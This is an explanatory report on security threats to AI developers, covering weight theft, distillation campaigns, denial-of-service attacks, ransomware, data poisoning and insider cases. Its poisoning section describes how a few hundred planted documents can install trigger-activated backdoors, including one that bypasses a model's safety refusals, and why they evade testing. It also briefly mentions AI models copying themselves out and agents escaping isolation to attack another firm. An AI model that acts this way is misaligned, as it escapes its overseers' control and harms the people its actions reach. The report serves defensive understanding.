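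The isolated network is for developing models, training them and using them internally. A company that wants to sell a model over the internet would need a copy outside that network, and RAND says more research is needed before such a copy could meet SL5. For now, a company probably cannot sell wide access to a model and protect it as well as a fully isolated one.

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attack by a state. If the links cannot, staff would have to carry large transfers on physical disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The draft treats the possibility that an AI model might try to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific measures for a later version. Four months after the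 draft's date, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, which makes the need for those measures look more urgent.

### Why research methods are harder to guard

Weights are in some ways easier to protect than research secrets, because they are a single large file that few people need to read in full. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues looked at algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and know-how that substantially improve AI systems. One insight may exist at the same time in code, documents, chat messages, experimental systems and a researcher's memory. Someone can pass on certain insights in a short conversation or pick them up by looking at a screen. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a terabyte file for months would not stop the theft of a few lines of code.

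Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 routes to such insights, again in nine categories, and propose five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for the same five classes of attacker. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary company security. ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets, separate parts of the network and measures against insiders. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company might have to move research into isolated buildings and restrict its researchers' travel, remote work and communication.

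This would hinder research more than guarding a file does, because researchers often make progress by discussing each other's results. A company that applied ISL5 to everything might slow its own research more than theft would. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which insights are worth protecting at the expense of slower research.

Whether model weights or research secrets are more useful to a thief depends partly on who the thief is. A criminal gang could do little with a new training method, because using it would take thousands of chips. A rival developer or a state with its own chips could use the method in every later model, and over several years might gain more from it than from one set of weights.

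Stolen files can also reveal unpublished methods. Anthropic describes a hacking group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, that stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system from the manufacturer. The group analysed it for several days and worked out the product's architecture, parts list and suppliers. A thief could presumably study an AI company's source code in the same way.

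### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation is often legitimate. AI companies regularly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation attacks on Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns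 because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same request.

The companies seem to have wanted more than plain answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which can help train another model, and write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

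Other American developers reported similar activity. OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee in February that Chinese companies were getting around its restrictions through intermediaries, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three that Anthropic had named. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

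Anthropic published much larger figures in the same month. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists them by company. The totals cover different periods, so the daily averages below, calculated from them, give a fairer comparison.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
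| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

Alibaba's total is more than nine times the February figure for all three companies combined. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations, some containing sensitive information, to Claude and trained models on its replies. Such traffic would be harder to recognise because real people had written the questions.

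At the end of September OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of extracting the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before they answer. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that the campaign began on 1 July and that OpenAI had completely blocked it by 28 July. More than 15,000 users had sent similar requests. OpenAI linked a core of these users to Moonshot but was unsure whether they all belonged to one group. It said that nobody had hacked its systems or opened stored conversations.

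### How strong the accusations are

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data that matched senior staff, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. Most of this evidence is in private logs that outsiders cannot easily check. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it supports American export controls on chips and cites the campaigns as an argument for them. But Helen Toner, a researcher on China and AI and a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models (Toner, 2026).

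It is much less clear how much the Chinese companies gained. Anthropic claims that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but a count of requests cannot establish this. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, before the burst of requests that OpenAI described, which came on 24 and 25 July and included up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. Those requests cannot have helped to train the version already released, though earlier ones might have, and Moonshot could use all of them to train a later model.

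The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. In April its embassy called a White House claim of "industrial-scale" distillation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and in September its Ministry of Commerce called the American agencies' claims "groundless and legally unsound". China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to restrict its AI models, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September figures. Moonshot had not answered OpenAI's accusation when The Register reported it, according to Playtech's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema”*.

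Some critics object that buying a model's answers is not theft. The owner loses no file, and the buyer may well have paid, since Anthropic noticed shared payment methods among DeepSeek's accounts. Computer Weekly points out that the American developers are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. OpenAI argues that training on publicly available material can be fair use, but authors and publishers dispute this in court.

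The developers' best answer is that they never agreed to sell their models' answers for this purpose. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers to use its answers to build competing models, and the accused companies allegedly used false accounts to get around such rules. Playtech notes that this would break a contract, but that distillation is not automatically illegal. Calling it "theft" is therefore contested, and an AI company may have less legal recourse here than against someone who breaks in and copies the weights. The commercial harm could still be considerable. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

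A copy made this way is also likely to lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic warns that distilled models could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, particularly if their makers publish the weights. This is plausible, but the danger depends on how much of the relevant ability the copy acquires. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February aimed mainly at programming, reasoning and the use of software tools.

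AI companies can do more about distillation than about stolen weights, because the copying takes place on their own service, where they can interrupt it. In October, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported early results from new safeguards. These reduced both the data distillers could collect and the reasoning they extracted by 90 to 99 per cent. The safeguards could wrongly block legitimate requests in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases, and some developers had to change their software. Anthropic measured these results itself, and distillers may adapt. They can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale considers harder to stop than direct attacks.

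## Outside attacks that stop or corrupt a service

Some attackers want to stop an AI company's service or make its answers unreliable, unlike distillers, who need the service to keep running so they can copy its answers. These attackers can sometimes do this without entering the company's systems, by sending more requests than the service can handle or by publishing text that the company later uses for training.

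### Why AI services are easy to overload

A denial-of-service attack overloads a service with requests so that real users cannot reach it. Most attackers send the traffic from many machines at once, which makes it a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. They often use a botnet, a network of hijacked home routers, cameras and other devices. Some attacks fill the victim's network connections with junk traffic. In a reflection attack, the attacker poses as the victim and sends small queries to other people's servers, which send much larger replies to the victim. Other attackers imitate customers and send requests that the service has to process.

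Imitating customers could work particularly well against an AI company. Pasting in a long document and asking for a detailed analysis takes a few seconds and costs the sender almost nothing, but the company's chips may have to work on the answer for much longer. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers that each answer one question at a time, so together they provide 1,000 server-seconds of work every second. These numbers are invented, and real servers handle several questions at once.

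| | Questions per second | Server-seconds per question | Server-seconds needed each second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 400 | 2 | 800 |
| Attacker | 25 | 20 | 500 |
| Total | 425 | | 1,300 |

The attacker sends only 6 per cent of the questions, but the company falls another 300 server-seconds behind every second. If it answers questions in the order they arrive, someone who asks a question ten minutes into the attack will wait about three minutes for the servers to start on it. When the attack stops, the company has 200 server-seconds a second to spare, so it needs another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

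The attacker needs very little equipment for this. If each question contains 100 kilobytes of text, the attack uses 20 megabits a second, which many home internet connections can carry. Just over ten of these questions a second would use up the company's spare capacity. If the same servers delivered ordinary web pages that took two milliseconds each, an attacker would need more than 100,000 requests a second to do the same.

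AI companies can limit how much each account uses, refuse very long questions or serve paying customers first. An attacker would therefore need many accounts or stolen keys to overload a service, but distillers and LLMjacking thieves already obtain these in large numbers.

AI companies sometimes run short of capacity without being attacked. On 2 March 2026, Anthropic's Claude website and apps went down while the company was dealing with what it called "unprecedented demand", according to Carrier Management (2026). Businesses that had built Claude into their own products were unaffected, which suggests an overload in one part of a service need not spread to the rest. An attacker would need to add much less traffic than usual to take down a service on such a day.

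### The attacks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

ChatGPT had several outages on 7 and 8 November 2023, and an attack may not have caused all of them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again* describes partial outages lasting about two and a half hours on 7 November and a major outage early the next morning, Pacific time. More outages began around midday on 8 November. At 19:49 OpenAI attributed these later outages to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals ChatGPT Is Being DDoS-ed*.

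*OpenAI confirms ChatGPT suffered DDoS attack* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, dates the start of the attacks to 7 November. It says that OpenAI at first blamed exceptionally high demand and that service returned to normal on 9 November. The attacks therefore disrupted ChatGPT for between several hours and two days, though the service worked for part of that time. About 100 million people a week were then using ChatGPT.

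A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, but OpenAI did not name an attacker. The group said it chose OpenAI because the company had explored investment opportunities in Israel, according to Insurance Journal (2023), which described the group as linked to Russia. The group posted its claim at 15:05, nearly five hours before OpenAI's statement about abnormal traffic. This timing makes the claim slightly more credible, although ChatGPT was already visibly failing when the group posted.

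The group claimed further attacks on ChatGPT that December. According to Axios' *Anonymous Sudan hacking group sets sights on ChatGPT* (2023), the group was unlikely to be breaking into OpenAI's internal networks, and attacks of this kind are more of a nuisance for users. That seems right for occasional users, but a business with a product built on the model may have to stop work until service resumes.

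The disruption at the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 lasted longer. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, and its app soon overtook ChatGPT on Apple's chart of free apps. *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), by the security company NSFOCUS, records two waves of attacks on DeepSeek's chat service, on 20 and 25 January, which lasted over an hour on average. Three more hit the interface for developers between 25 and 27 January and averaged 35 minutes. On 28 January, Chinese time, DeepSeek announced that it was under large-scale attack and moved its services to new internet addresses. Attackers hit the new addresses twice that day.

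DeepSeek temporarily limited new registrations but let existing users log in, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. The service never went completely offline, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek faces malicious attacks after surging in popularity* (2025). Limiting registrations makes it harder for an attacker to open new accounts, but it also turned away real customers in the week when most people first heard of DeepSeek.

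The attack waves that NSFOCUS recorded total only about five hours, while TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025) says the disruption lasted several days. NSFOCUS may have missed some attacks. The Chinese security company XLab said the attacks began on 3 or 4 January, more than two weeks before R1 came out. It also saw at least two botnets join on 30 January, when attack commands rose to more than 100 times their level two days earlier, according to the state-run Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). But DeepSeek was also gaining users very quickly, and nobody has published figures that separate their traffic from the attackers'.

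No group is known to have claimed the DeepSeek attacks. NSFOCUS concluded that a professional team had probably planned them, partly because the attackers followed DeepSeek to its new addresses so quickly. Their speed is weak evidence of this, since anyone can look up the address of a public website. NSFOCUS traced 20 per cent of the attacking infrastructure to the United States, 17 per cent to the United Kingdom and 9 per cent to Australia. But many of the attacks were reflection attacks, in which the traffic comes from other people's servers, so the location of the servers is a poor guide to where the attackers were.

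### Attacks on this scale in 2026

No major AI provider appears to have publicly blamed a 2026 outage on a denial-of-service attack. When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed within about half an hour of each other on 3 September, OpenAI blamed a routing error and none of the companies reported an attack, though many people wondered about a common cause, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*.

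The social network Bluesky confirmed that an attack in mid-August lasted about 24 hours. The 313 Team, a group backed by Iran, claimed responsibility for that attack and a similar one on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Researchers' early findings suggest that the group used a DDoS-for-hire service, according to TechRadar's *Bluesky reveals recent outage was caused by major DDoS attack* (2026). If so, a group may not need its own botnet to disrupt a large service for a day.

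Most attacks are much shorter. Between July and September, Cloudflare (2026), whose network protects more than 20 per cent of the web, blocked 18.2 million floods aimed at network connections, about three times as many as in the same months of 2025. Of these, 96 per cent ended within ten minutes. Very large attacks, above one terabit a second, fell from 805 in the previous quarter to 251, possibly because the authorities had broken up four large botnets earlier in the year.

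One record-breaking flood of traffic lasted only 35 seconds, but the faults that such a burst sets off can take hours or days to clear, according to Cloudflare's (2026) report on the first half of the year. The same report shows that politics affects the number of attacks. Within 72 hours of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began on 28 February, researchers counted 149 claims of attacks on 110 organisations in 16 countries. Nearly half of the organisations were government bodies.

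It is less clear how often attackers choose AI companies. Attack traffic against them rose by as much as 347 per cent in September 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025), but this figure is hard to interpret without the starting level. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* lists generative AI services among the heavily targeted customers in a quarter when the largest attack reached 31.4 terabits a second. Cloudflare sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them. It also says that its network can carry 500 terabits a second, about 16 times the size of that attack, which suggests that a well-protected AI company could survive even a very large one.

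A flood of questions that each take a lot of computing time to answer would be harder to stop this way. In the invented example above, the attacker uses a fiftieth of a gigabit a second, while Cloudflare classes anything under one gigabit a second as small in its statistics. Filters that detect unusual traffic volumes might miss it. The AI company would have to recognise the attack from the accounts involved and the computing time they used.

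### Ransomware and data-wiping attacks

Ransomware makes files unusable until the victim pays, while wiping software destroys them permanently. Wiping suits an attacker who wants to do damage and does not expect payment. Both require access to the victim's systems, which a flood does not. Cloudflare's 2026 threat report calls ransomware "a simple login event" because attackers now often start with stolen credentials and move between systems without setting off the usual alerts. An intruder with the kind of access gained at Railway might have tried to encrypt or delete data instead of stealing keys.

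One likely target at an AI company is the control software that assigns models to servers, sends each question to the right group of chips and checks who is asking. Without it, the company could have no practical way to serve customers, even with thousands of working chips and an undamaged copy of its model. Engineers would have to rebuild the software from clean copies. They would also have to replace credentials and check each machine for hidden access before reconnecting it, or the attacker could return.

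Attackers could also encrypt or wipe the storage that holds the model's weights, training checkpoints and customers' files. The damage would depend mainly on whether the company had copies that the intruder could not reach. With a good copy, restoring the weights might be one of the quicker parts of the recovery, since a two-terabyte file takes less than half an hour to copy over a ten-gigabit-per-second link. Customers' files could be the worst loss, because the company cannot recreate them.

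The third target is the computers that control a data centre's power and cooling. If attackers disabled the cooling, operators would have to switch off the chips even if the AI software still worked. Modern chips generally slow down or shut themselves off before they overheat, so a long stoppage seems more likely than the destruction of many chips. A landlord or cloud company often owns these control systems, so an AI company that rents its space depends on that firm's security. Criminals have already attacked Bender, a supplier of power equipment, with ransomware, but attacking a supplier's files is much easier than taking control of the equipment in its customers' buildings.

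No ransomware or wiping attack is widely known to have stopped a major AI provider. This is only modestly reassuring, because companies do not always explain their outages and the largest AI services have existed for only a few years. Criminals who break into AI companies can also make money quickly by selling stolen access, which may make extortion less attractive to them, but a hostile state or political group would not need to profit from a wiping attack.

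### Data poisoning and hidden triggers

The effects of floods and ransomware are obvious, but an attacker can also leave a service running and change what it does. Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the public web, including personal sites and blogs, so anyone can publish text that may end up in the training data. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training collection.

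The attacker may want a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A backdoor might make a model reveal private data, write insecure code or answer dangerous questions that it would otherwise refuse. An innocent user could also set it off by asking the model to read a web page that contains the trigger.

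Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. One earlier study used 0.1 per cent. This would make large models fairly safe, because even a tiny percentage of their training text is an enormous amount. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford.

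### The 250-document experiment

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights). They gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers commonly do, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a made-up keyword, then random gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the keyword. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

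They then gave the models 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the keyword, and measured how unpredictable the resulting text was. On their scale, an increase of 50 meant the text had clearly deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size showed an increase of more than 200 after the keyword but still wrote coherently without it. The attack failed with 100 documents.

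The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but poisoning it took no more documents. The 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training text. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the text, as was previously assumed, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could plausibly write and publish 250 web pages, but 155,000 would take much more work and be easier to notice.

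Souly and colleagues also continued training a partly trained model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then tested fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and refuse dangerous requests. They trained a version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger followed them, and needed about the same number of poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

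The fine-tuning result may be more worrying than the gibberish result, because it involved getting round a safeguard. An attacker would find fine-tuning data harder to reach, since it does not simply come from the open web. But developers often buy it from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that someone could infiltrate those contractors. Researchers have studied this route less. An employee of the AI company could also plant examples in the data directly.

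### What the experiment leaves open

None of this shows that 250 web pages could put a dangerous backdoor into a leading commercial model. Davies and Gal (2025), two of the researchers, wrote in a short summary that the attack works "regardless of model size", but the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights of the largest model tested would take up about 26 gigabytes. RAND puts the weights of the most advanced models at terabytes, so those models may be 40 or more times larger. The number of documents needed stayed so steady across the four sizes tested that a sudden thousandfold rise would be surprising, but this study alone can't rule that out.

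The researchers chose gibberish partly because it is harmless and easy to measure. Anthropic says in its account of the study that earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safeguards. Producing such behaviours might take more documents, or might be impossible for an attacker who can reach only the web text.

A commercial model goes through fine-tuning and safety training after it has learned from web text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoors would survive this later training. Earlier studies give some reason to think they could, but one used smaller models and less realistic amounts of text, and another did not plant its backdoors in the web text. In the language-switching experiment, the backdoor gradually weakened as the researchers continued training on clean text. How quickly it weakened depended on how they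 had inserted it.

The attacker must also get the poisoned pages into the training data. Developers discard much of what they collect from the web, and an outsider cannot easily tell what they kept. Anthropic argues that this was always the attacker's main difficulty, so knowing the exact number of documents helps defenders more than attackers. This argument is reasonable for careful developers, but a company that trains on whatever it can download is much easier to attack this way.

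### Why a corrupted model can be worse than an outage

Users notice when ChatGPT stops working, but a corrupted model might answer millions of people for months without being detected. Every customer would receive the same flaw, including those who use the model through a cloud company, so getting the same model from several suppliers would not protect them. If the developer had published the weights, it could not recall downloaded copies.

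Customers may also act on what a corrupted model produces. If a trigger made the model write insecure code, programmers might build that code into their own products, where it would remain after the model was withdrawn. The company and its customers would then have to work out which past answers they could still trust. That review could cost far more than an outage of a few hours, and it might still leave them unsure.

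However, a backdoor does no harm unless someone triggers it, and one that produces gibberish is less dangerous than one that produces wrong answers that look normal. For example, a site owner could put the trigger on web pages to make a model useless whenever it read them. This would be like a small outage, because users would report the strange answers and the company would probably find out fairly soon.

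### How a company might find the corruption

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. The poisoned versions of Llama performed about as well as clean ones on standard tests and still refused harmful questions when the trigger was missing. Phrases that resembled the trigger usually did not activate the backdoor, so a tester who came close would get no hint. Testing every possible trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases.

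Checking the training data before use may be easier. Software can detect pages of random gibberish fairly reliably, and many near-identical pages appearing on the web at the same time are suspicious. But a page of code with one subtle security flaw looks much like millions of ordinary pages. Poisoned documents can also be very rare. In the largest experiment, they made up only about one in 620,000 documents, assuming the ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones.

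Anthropic points out that defenders have the advantage of acting second. The attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the finished model, and the developer may use methods that the attacker did not foresee. Researchers are working on ways to uncover a model's hidden behaviours, and a developer that keeps good records of where its data came from can look for the source of anything odd. It could then remove the suspect pages and retrain, though for a large model this might take months and cost a great deal.

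An intruder might instead alter a finished model or the software that runs it, which is much easier to detect. The company can compute a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and regularly compare it with the fingerprints of the copies on its servers, since changing even one number in the weights changes the fingerprint. This check would not detect poisoned training data, because the company would have taken the fingerprint from a model that was already poisoned.

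## Insiders who steal, sabotage or make unauthorised changes

A changed digital fingerprint can reveal that an outsider has altered a model's weights, but an employee who approves new versions could record a matching fingerprint for the altered file. Insiders have similar advantages against many other defences. They already have a valid login, and perhaps a badge, so they don't have to break in first. They know which files are worth taking and which machines the service cannot run without. Engineers also change the live system constantly and sometimes make mistakes, so an insider can pass off deliberate damage as an error.

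Insiders do harm in five main ways. Some steal for money or to help a rival, and some sabotage their colleagues' work over a grievance. Others change a live product without permission, perhaps believing they are improving it. Outsiders can also bribe or threaten an employee into helping them, or get one of their own people hired under a false identity. An employee who carelessly leaves a password in a public file fits none of these categories, and a criminal who finds the password is still an outsider.

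### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems in its AI data centres. Prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered Google's TPU chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Prosecutors have given figures ranging from more than 500 files to more than 1,000. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, Ding downloaded the material to his own computer.

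After the copying began, the Chinese start-up Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, in China. One of Zhisuan's documents described Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he appeared to be at the office.

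In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

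The judge thought the standard sentencing range of zero to six months did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Even so, a year in prison may not deter someone who expects the stolen files to help him run his own company. On 19 October the US State Department also sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three linked firms, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

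It is unclear how much the theft cost Google or helped Zhisuan. Plans for a ten-thousand-chip system are of limited use to a start-up that cannot get that many chips. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets, but the jury disagreed.

### xAI's suit against a former engineer

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had helped to develop its chatbot Grok, on 28 August 2025. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025), xAI alleges that Li took trade secrets that July, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling $7 million of xAI shares. xAI also claims that he confessed in meetings and in a handwritten note, but had changed the password to an account containing the files, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. Li denies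 wrongdoing, and the suit against him was still open in June 2026.

On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order requiring Li to hand over his devices and passwords for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) also barred him from working on generative AI for any competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion. The order was not a finding that he had stolen anything. Li's lawyer raised concerns that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

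xAI also sued OpenAI, but Lin dismissed that case for good on 15 June 2026. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. xAI had pointed to a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin considered it routine to ask candidates about their past work, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it never acquired xAI's secrets.

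The early order against Li may have weakened xAI's case against OpenAI. OpenAI withdrew its job offer after the order, so Li never started work there and xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used what he allegedly took. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that possessing a secret is not enough to count as misappropriation under California law. The owner must show that the rival acquired, disclosed or used it.

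Such proof is particularly difficult to find for AI models, since even their developers cannot fully explain how they produce their answers. In an earlier case about self-driving cars, a court relied partly on how quickly a company founded by a rival's former executive had progressed. The company had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after he left the rival, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time. This argument would be weaker against a large AI developer, because all the leading companies improve their models quickly. A company that loses files to a rival may therefore never learn how much the loss harmed it.

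### The ByteDance intern

A grievance often motivates sabotage, which gives the insider nothing to sell. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for allegedly disrupting AI model training in June and July. The intern, a doctoral student, was unhappy with how the company had allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). In an internal notice quoted by Marketing-Interactive, ByteDance accused him of writing and modifying code to attack a research project's training tasks, wasting resources.

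The case became public in October through posts on Chinese social media. According to Fortune (2024), posts put the damage at up to $10 million and claimed that the intern had attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless". Other posts claimed that he had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors. ByteDance confirmed the sabotage but called the claims about the processors and millions of dollars in damage "greatly exaggerated", according to heise online's *Rumors "greatly exaggerated"*. The company said its main AI models were unaffected.

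ByteDance later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million, plus expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal notes that Chinese companies rarely sue interns, let alone for so much. The sum gives some idea of the damage, but may not match the actual loss because ByteDance also wanted to discourage others. There seems to be no public report of a verdict.

Suppose each processor costs $2 an hour. Losing the work of 8,000 processors would then cost $16,000 an hour, so the damage would reach $1.1 million in just under three days and $10 million in about 26. Sabotage could continue for either period if engineers thought they were dealing with an ordinary fault. ByteDance's machine-learning team had trouble finding the source of the disruption, according to Chinese media cited in Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model*.

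Training runs often fail or give disappointing results for innocent reasons, so a team might spend weeks changing a model's design to fix a problem that someone was causing on purpose.

### The change to Grok's instructions

Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they asked about something else. xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. A system prompt is the standing instructions a company adds to users' conversations. Unlike data poisoning, changing it requires no training and can affect every user at once.

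xAI said the change broke its internal rules and that someone had got round its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It reversed the change and promised to stop employees from altering the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts and planned to monitor the chatbot around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved.

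The public has only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised. The explanation is plausible, but blaming an unnamed employee can also limit the damage to a company's reputation. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Any precautions it took after that incident did not prevent the change in May.

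Publishing the chatbot's prompt helps outsiders spot a subtler change, such as an instruction to recommend a particular company's products, provided the chatbot uses the published version.

### Recruited staff and impostors

Criminals and intelligence agencies can also bribe or coerce an employee who would never have acted alone. *Beyond Cybercriminals* (Manraj, 2025) cites an average ransom payment of $2.73 million for stolen data in 2024. Manraj, who heads a software company, argues that even a small share of such a payment could tempt an employee to help hackers. A tenth would be $273,000. A state that wanted a leading model's weights could afford much more, or threaten an employee's relatives instead.

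Well-documented public cases of outsiders recruiting AI company insiders to steal secrets are hard to find. Their scarcity is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, since both sides have good reason to keep quiet. Ding's case is not a clear example, because prosecutors said he started copying files before Rongshu offered him a job. Hiring a rival's engineer for his skills does not count either, unless the new employer asks for the rival's secrets.

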